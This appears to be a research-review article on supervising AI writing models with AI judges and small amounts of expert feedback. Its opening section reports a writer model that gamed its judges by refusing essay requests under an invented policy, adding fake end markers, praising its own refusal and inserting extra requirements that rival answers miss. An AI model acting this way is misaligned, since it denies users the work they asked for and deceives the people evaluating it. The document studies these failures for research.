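A judge's agreement with the gold standard on fixed texts was a poor guide to how well it trained writers. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold standard slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but most writers trained against the larger judge reached its maximum score of 9 while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger score-only judges delayed this over-optimisation but didn't prevent it, and neither did a drift penalty. Rubrics written by the gold standard raised an untrained judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but writers still learned to exploit the trained judge that used them.

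Longer reasoning made the judge more effective. The 8-billion-parameter judge in the last row wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per answer. Versions that wrote about 200 or 40 tokens agreed less with the gold standard and generally produced weaker writers, and over-optimisation was worst at 40 tokens.

With the judges that had copied reasoning, the writer models' gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Although the scores made it look as if these judges had solved the problem, the sudden rise suggested that the writer models had discovered a trick. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of the models, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same trick throughout.

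One request was for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The model refused, citing a "platform policy" that forbade it to write text. It then added a fake end-of-answer marker and a note praising the refusal as correct and clearly explained. Finally, it made up a policy that banned essays on this exact subject. The gold standard treated the invented policy as real and gave the answer a 9.

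The researchers had already designed the judge's instructions to resist such tricks, because earlier trials had produced similar ones. They rewrote the instructions to target this pattern specifically, but the gold standard still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, in which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. On creative writing, the trained Llama model beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. This small model, which had learned to refuse requests, ranked above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. On the benchmark's harder general requests, it scored only 39%.

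Switching from scores to comparisons didn't help. A Llama model trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder requests. Its answers contained fake end markers, repeated self-praise, and new requirements added to the user's request. The model's own answer met these requirements, so GPT-4.1 tended to mark down the other answer for missing them.

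The trick probably worked on both judges partly because the small judge copied the reasoning of the gold standard, gpt-oss-120b. Judges that reason alike are likely to make the same mistakes, so a text that fools one will often fool the other. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, so the weakness isn't limited to those two judges. However, OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and the experiment doesn't show whether the trick would work on another developer's judge. The two other writer models didn't reach comparable scores on the benchmark. The judges and writers were also well behind the best models of late 2026, which may be harder to fool but also better at finding tricks.

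A human reader would have rejected the refusals within seconds because they contained no essay. Milder exploits are harder to spot. If the writer model had learned to add a few unnecessary details to every story, each story might have seemed acceptable on its own, and the pattern might not have been obvious after reading 100 of them.

Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on adversarial examples, updating their instructions or rubrics during training, and combining several judges. Ye and Benton used expert judgements to correct a cheaper, weaker grader, and Meta's researchers used them to correct their rubrics. ETS likewise fixed exploits in e-rater as they appeared, first repeated paragraphs and then BABEL essays. But a training run tests a judge much faster than students can. A run of 1,200 steps, with at least 1,024 answers per step, produces over a million answers, any of which might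 exploit a new weakness.

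## Can a small amount of expert judgement supervise a large amount of training?

Experts can't judge every text in a training run, and an automated judge that nobody corrects tends to go wrong as training continues. Researchers have tried four ways to supervise training with a little human judgement: learning from editors' changes, collecting written criticism at intervals, deriving rubrics from published prose, and asking people only about doubtful cases. All four have worked in experiments, but independent professional writers have checked the prose produced by only the first.

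### Learning from editors' changes

An editor who improves a paragraph also creates a preference pair, because the edited version is presumably better than the draft. The two versions differ only where the editor saw a reason to change something. Two stories written separately may differ in plot, characters and length, and a preference label doesn't show which difference mattered.

Chakrabarty and colleagues, who compiled the Writing Quality Benchmark, trained their reward model on such pairs. They used LAMP, a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that writers from MFA programmes had edited, making about eight edits in each. Every paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. In one paragraph, a narrator sits in a car during a storm, and the rain intensifies, "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart". The editor ended that sentence at "intensified"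 and cut other flourishes, and the paragraph's score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

Each of the 1,000 paragraphs set aside for training gave four examples:

- the draft followed by the edited version, with the second marked as better
- the same two texts in the opposite order, with the first marked as better
- the draft alone, with its score
- the edited version alone, with its score.

The researchers used these 4,000 examples to train ModernBERT-Large, a small model that reads text but doesn't write it. They trained it both to score a single paragraph and to choose the better of two, and this version averaged 74.3% on the benchmark. A version trained only on scores averaged 73.4%, and one trained only on pairs 67.7%. The scores were therefore more useful than the pairs, which is inconvenient because editors produce pairs in their normal work but don't usually grade each draft.

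Written explanations also helped. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, averaged 57.6% after training on pairs alone and 70.2% when each pair came with an explanation of why one paragraph was better. Two professional writers wrote five sample explanations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest in the same manner.

The edits also served to train an editing model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to revise a paragraph in three steps:

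1. List the phrases that need work and name the fault in each, such as awkward wording or a lack of detail.
2. Write a replacement for each phrase.
3. Insert the replacements and leave everything else alone.

For each new draft, the editing model produced 20 revisions, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. Nine professional writers judged the results for 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. For each draft, three of them ranked the original, a randomly chosen revision and the reward model's pick. On average, the original ranked 2.26, the random revision 2.09 and the reward model's pick 1.58, where 1 is best. Editing alone helped only slightly, and most of the improvement came from the reward model's selection.

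The writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was more than three points. A developer could therefore rely on the model's preferences only when the gap is large.

This is good evidence that the reward model learned something about professional taste. But choosing among 20 revisions puts far less pressure on a reward model than a long training run does, and Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't train a writer model against theirs. One possible weakness is that the reward model favours cutting too much. In a published example about a novelist's father, the draft has about 270 words and scores 3.3, while the winning revision has about 170 words and scores 6.8. The experts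 also preferred the shorter version, but if most edits to padded AI drafts are cuts, a model trained against this reward could learn to keep cutting after the padding is gone. The reward model also did no better than guessing on StoryRMB, which uses whole stories.

Edits to AI drafts also contain little information about excellent prose, since the best texts in LAMP are repaired AI paragraphs. To score famous authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues had to add 180 human-written paragraphs to the training data. They gave paragraphs by award-winning authors a 10 and those by MFA students published in literary magazines a 7.5. The retrained model gave 50 award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, compared with 4.8 to 6.6 for AI models that wrote from short prompts. It had trained on only five of those authors, so it generalised to the others. However, all the added human paragraphs had high scores,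 so the model may partly have learned to recognise human authorship.

The media company Every is trying to learn from edits that its editor in chief, Kate Lee, made in the course of her job. Every's *Can AI Learn Good Judgment?* (2026) explains that prompts and style guides captured the rules Lee could put into words, but not her judgement when rules conflict, as when a repetition is lazy in one paragraph but essential to the rhythm of another. Her colleague Dan Shipper has therefore fine-tuned several models on 30,027 of her past suggestions. He wants a model that catches 90% of the edits Lee would make, makes suggestions she can accept 90% of the time, and makes no serious errors. Every hasn't reported whether any model meets that target. Even a model that did would have learned only to copy-edit sentences, which is a much narrower skill than judging a story.

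### Written criticism at intervals

Edits wear out as the writer model changes, like other labels, so Ye and Benton returned to their expert during training, in a loop:

1. Train the writer model against a cheap judge.
2. Stop when the expert's scores for the stories begin to fall.
3. Have the expert criticise some of the latest stories in writing.
4. Use the criticism to improve the cheap judge, then resume training.

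The writer model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the weaker judge was another copy of it. The expert was Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote a detailed critique of each story before scoring it from 0 to 100. The experiment measures how few expert judgements training needs, but because the expert was a model, it doesn't measure whether people would like the stories.

Training directly on the expert's scores raised the average score by 39 points, and Ye and Benton treated this as the largest possible gain. They measured every other method as a share of it:

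gain recovered = (final score − starting score) / 39

The unaided cheap judge recovered 8%, or about three points. The table compares this with the methods that used expert feedback. The judgement counts are approximate, and two are calculated from the published ratios. The last column estimates how long people would need, allowing six minutes to read and score a story, or 15 minutes if they also write a critique.

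| Training signal | Expert judgements | Gain recovered | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's scores for every story | 150,000 | 100% | 15,000 hours |
| Cheap judge with updated rubrics | 3,000 | up to 35% | 300 hours |
| Cheap judge fine-tuned on few critiques | 7,500 | about 80% | 1,875 hours |
| Cheap judge fine-tuned on many critiques | 50,000 | 100% | 12,500 hours |

To make a rubric, the expert model compared its own critiques of ten stories with the cheap judge's critiques and wrote instructions to correct the differences. The researchers generated 20 rubrics this way, tested them against the expert's scores on 800 other stories, and used the best three together. They then trained the writer 50 steps at a time, and the expert checked 100 stories after each stretch. Choosing rubrics and checking for decline took most of the 3,000 judgements, and both need only scores, which is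 why the human time is so low. Almost all the improvement came by the first update, and later rubrics barely helped, perhaps because the writer had already learned to exploit weaknesses that instructions couldn't fix.

Fine-tuning worked better because it changed the cheap judge itself. The judge learned to reproduce the expert's critiques, and the researchers updated it with critiques of new stories every few hundred steps. The cheapest version began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 every 500 steps. Starting with far fewer would have been counterproductive, because training on a small number of critiques made the judge agree with the expert less than it had before training.

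Critiques take longer to write than scores, so the savings would be smaller with human experts. Using a third as many stories would cut the time by only a sixth, and using a twentieth as many would cut it to an eighth. But the loop removes the wait for ratings at every training step. A batch of 1,500 critiques would take 375 hours, so 50 critics could finish it in a working day.

Ye and Benton repeated the experiment with a stronger writer, Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote plans for AI safety experiments. The unaided judge recovered 39% of the possible gain, and rubrics did no better. Fine-tuning recovered the full gain with a tenth as many expert judgements.

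### Why criticism was worth more than scores

Ye and Benton trained another judge on as many stories as the most expensive version, but gave it only the expert's scores. Each update restored this judge's agreement with the expert, but the agreement was soon lost because the writer over-optimised against the judge within 200 steps. A judge trained on the expert's criticism but no scores recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as one trained on both with the same number of stories.

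A score doesn't identify what the expert disliked. Suppose the expert gives a story 55 because its last paragraph spells out the moral. If many of the low-scoring stories are also set in the rain, a judge trained only on scores may learn to give rainy stories lower scores. The writer can then raise its score by removing the rain without fixing the ending. If the expert also provides a critique that identifies the ending as the problem, the judge needs fewer examples to learn what the expert disliked.

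The judges trained on criticism also wrote a critique before scoring each new story, while the score-only judge gave a score immediately. Their advantage may come partly from reasoning before scoring rather than from richer feedback in training. Separating the two effects would require testing a judge that reasons before scoring but was trained only on the expert's scores.

Human experts could also be harder to learn from than Claude Opus 4.1. Its repeated scores for the same story varied by only about four or five points, and its instructions described a consistent taste, including a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophical musings. Fifty human critics would have different tastes, and some would contradict one another. A judge trained on all their critiques might learn a blend of tastes that none of them holds.

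Opus's scores were the final measure of quality, so a trick that raised them without improving the writing would also have counted as a gain. When the researchers trained the writing model on those scores for too long, it began to produce much the same story again and again. Opus scored each story separately, so its scores couldn't reflect the repetition, and the researchers had to choose a cut-off point by hand.

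### Rubrics learned from published prose

At Meta, Li and colleagues tried to avoid collecting new judgements altogether. They assumed that well-regarded published prose is better than a model's attempt at the same passage, then searched for rubrics that would score it higher. Ordinary AI-written rubrics had done the opposite on their academic papers. The search worked like this:

1. A model writes a replacement for a section removed from a published paper.
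2. Another model reads the rest of the paper and follows a set of instructions to write a rubric for that section.
3. A judge scores the human and AI versions against the rubric. The human score minus the AI score is the gap.
4. An optimiser model sees the gaps and the judge's reasons, starting with the worst cases, and rewrites the instructions to widen the gap.
5. The cycle repeats, and the researchers keep the instructions that work best.

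The researchers told the optimiser to widen the gap between the human and AI marks for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". On five papers that the optimiser hadn't seen, the gap went from −4.2 points to +2.76 in five rounds. Most of this came from harsher marks for the AI. Its average fell by 4.9 points to 2.7 over the run, while the human average rose by 1.6 to 5.0. These final averages are only 2.3 points apart, so they probably come from a different round than the peak. The researchers chose the best round by its results on the same five papers, so +2.76 is a slightly optimistic estimate.

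The new instructions gave most weight to keeping material in its proper section. For example, they penalised a related-work section that described the authors' own method. They also treated leaving things out as a sign of good judgement. Some of the rules are too strict. One tells the judge to mark down an abstract that gives exact results, which would penalise the abstracts by Ye and Benton and by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

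Li and colleagues then used such rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, to write missing sections of papers, continue novels from the middle of a scene, and write sections of Wikipedia articles. GPT-5.6, which hadn't served as the judge in training, scored the results on a scale where the human original gets 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
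| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

The trained model's lead on stories is less impressive because it had trained on the test's rubrics and the other models hadn't. The test on papers is fairer because the model had trained on only two of its three sets of rubrics. That test counted each model's lowest score across the three sets. On the set it hadn't trained on, the trained model scored 9.6, up from 8.4 before training and level with Claude Opus 5.5.

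Using several sets also exposed over-optimisation. When the model had trained on only the first set, its score on that set rose from 8.1 to 11.0, above the human original, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A developer with only the first set would have missed this fall. Training on both sets brought the second score back to 10.4.

The story rubrics didn't detect a change that a reader would notice quickly. After training, the model's sentences averaged 27 words, up from 13 before training and compared with 17 in the human originals. It also used 50% more semicolons than the novelists. The researchers then added a program that compared 12 countable features of each text, such as sentence length and punctuation, with those of the original. This brought the average sentence down to about 20 words, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the difference in sentence length evidently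 didn't affect the rubric judge's scoring.

Li and colleagues suspect that the model or the judge used in training was too weak for Wikipedia articles. Good rubrics do need a good judge, since Qwen3.5-27B still scored AI prose above the human originals when it applied the learned story rubrics itself. The writing model may also have lacked the facts for the articles, which no rubric could supply.

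The researchers also compared the texts, without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on paper sections and 19 to 1 on story continuations. Random guessing would favour the trained model by at least 16 to 2 less than once in a thousand attempts. But the researchers had designed the method, so they knew which faults it was meant to remove, and they could have recognised the trained model by its long sentences. The paper sections came from their own papers, so they were experts on the content but perhaps also attached to their own way of presenting it.

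The untrained model was also a weak baseline. It scored only 2.8 on stories, and the researchers complained that it ignored the novel's style and relied on clichéd similes. Beating it shows that training improved a weak model, but not that the trained model writes as well as the human authors, or even as well as Claude Opus 5. Independent readers would have to compare the trained model with both.

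The method also assumes that the published text is better, which isn't always true. Both experts and lay readers preferred excerpts by models fine-tuned on authors' books to those by MFA writers. If the AI version of a passage is clearer than the original, the optimiser will still search for criteria that give it a lower score, and the rubric may penalise clarity.

Li and colleagues checked this by applying their rubrics to papers that an AI model had rated for quality. Human sections scored higher than GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in the best papers, 0.95 in average ones and 0.37 in the worst. The trend suggests that the rubric scores reflect quality. But the human text still scored higher in the worst papers, so either GPT-5.6 writes worse than researchers who write badly, or the rubrics partly reward human authorship.

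The choice of published texts also determines whose taste the model learns. The story rubrics came from out-of-copyright novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, so their standard is prose from about a century ago. That standard suits the task of continuing such a novel, but good contemporary fiction might score poorly on the same rubrics.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

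Another way to save expert time is to let an AI judge label the easy pairs and have people label the hard ones. Miranda and colleagues took this approach in 2024, when they trained a model to predict which preference pairs would benefit most from a human label. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a project at Microsoft, found the hard pairs by looking for labels that don't fit the overall pattern:

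1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, then scores both texts in each pair.
3. If the text that GPT-4o chose scores much higher, the label stands. If it scores much lower, the label is probably a mistake, and the system reverses it.
4. People label pairs in the uncertain region between these extremes.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the safest AI labels, with each human label counted several times, and the process repeats.

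On a set of chatbot conversations, this raised agreement with human labels from 74.7% to 89.6%, with people labelling only 6% of the pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with people labelling 7% of the pairs. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less. Writer models trained on the mixed labels did slightly better than models trained entirely on human labels, though the judge in that comparison was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

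Agreement of nearly 90% is higher than is usually possible with ordinary human labels, because raters often disagree. So the labels in these tests were probably more consistent than readers' opinions of fiction would be. Xu and colleagues didn't test literary prose.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sent the pairs their reward model was uncertain about to a stronger AI judge instead of a person. This made better use of the expensive judge than sending it random pairs, but it adds no human judgement, so any bias in the stronger judge remains.

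### Doubt that labels can't remove

For prose, the difficulty is that a pair may be doubtful because readers disagree about it. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates this from doubt that comes from the judge's own ignorance:

total uncertainty = readers' disagreement + judge's ignorance

Suppose an AI judge predicts a 50% chance that a reader will prefer story A to story B. It may have a hundred votes that split evenly, in which case another vote will change almost nothing. Or it may have no votes and give equal probability to 90% of readers preferring A and 90% preferring B, in which case a few votes would show which story most readers prefer. One can measure both the uncertainty that more votes could remove and the uncertainty that would remain in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

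| Situation | Total uncertainty | Readers' disagreement | Judge's ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers split evenly | 1.00 | 1.00 | about 0 |
| 90% favour one story, but the judge doesn't know which | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

A system that ranks pairs by total uncertainty treats these as equally good uses of an expert's time. Lail tested ranking by the judge's ignorance instead, on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. When the system could send a tenth of the pairs for more labels, ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well, but that rule is no help with a new batch of stories, because none of them has any labels yet.

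People disagree about many of the cases that AI judges get wrong. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected five human labels for each turn of a conversation, and AI judges did best where the five people agreed most. A system that sends its hardest pairs to experts will therefore often pay for labels on pairs where the experts disagree. Collecting several labels per pair can show how divided readers are, but a single label won't reveal a right answer.

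Asking the judge how sure it is doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In Lail's experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra had to predict the rolls of loaded dice from written descriptions. When the description contained no useful information, its stated confidence still averaged 91 out of 100. Stated confidence worked better in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), where a judge decided which of two stories was more like a third. The judge agreed with people 92.8% of the time when it gave its highest confidence, and about as often as chance when its confidence was low. Similarity is easier to judge than quality, so a developer would have to test stated confidence on their own task.

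Choosing cases carefully made no difference in the only one of these experiments that tested selection on fiction. Ye and Benton picked stories for expert criticism in three ways: at random, by how much the cheap judge's repeated scores varied, and by how far the judge disagreed with the expert. All three methods produced rubrics that matched the expert equally well. But they chose only a handful of stories for each prompt, so selection might matter more when people label thousands.

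The most serious weakness of sending experts only the pairs an AI judge is unsure about is that a biased judge can be wrong with high confidence. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 pairs, 9,000 of them with high confidence, and 10% of those 9,000 labels are wrong. Its labels on the other 1,000 are no better than chance. Perfect experts who relabel those 1,000 pairs will correct about 500 mistakes, but the 900 high-confidence mistakes will remain. If the longer text was wrongly chosen in most of those 900, the reward model will still learn to reward length.

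People therefore need to check some of the confident cases as well. At an error rate of 10%, a random sample of 300 would contain about 30 mistakes and estimate the rate to within about 3.4 percentage points. That is enough to show whether nearly all the mistakes favour longer texts. Xu and colleagues include such a check before people start labelling, but it covers less than 0.1% of the pairs and tests only for a serious mismatch with human preferences.

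### What each method still needs from people

The methods replace different parts of an expert's work, so each leaves people with a different job.

| Method | What people supply | Amount in the experiment | Who judged the final writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' changes | Edited paragraphs with scores | 1,282 paragraphs | Nine professional writers |
| Written criticism | Critiques of the model's latest stories | About 7,500 for 80% of the gain, all by an AI | Claude Opus 4.1 |
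| Rubrics from published prose | Texts to use as the standard | 52 paper sections to develop the first rubrics, 2,244 to train the writer | The researchers |
| Labels for doubtful cases | Choices between two texts | 6–7% of the pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

The numbers of edits and labels aren't directly comparable, because editing a paragraph takes much longer than choosing between two. Edits and critiques also identify particular faults, so they can teach an AI judge something new about prose. A label on a doubtful pair shows only which paragraph the expert prefers, so it is most useful when the judge already understands the task and makes scattered mistakes.

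When a model is trained on published prose, someone has to choose which books or papers it should imitate, and that choice replaces thousands of separate ratings. The texts also have to suit the purpose, so prize-winning novels are poor examples for a model learning to write cover letters. Many everyday kinds of writing have no large collection of texts that experts have judged excellent.

Criticism is the only one of the four that, as tested, brings in expert opinion on new kinds of writing as the model changes. Meta's loop also looks for new faults, but always by comparison with the same published texts. If a model develops a habit that this comparison gives no reason to penalise, such as ending every story the same way, someone still has to notice it.

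All four methods also need people to read the finished writing, which costs much less than supervising the training. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their writers $100 for every ten sets of texts they ranked, so the 300 rankings in their test cost about $3,000. By comparison, 7,500 human critiques at $35 an hour would cost about $66,000.
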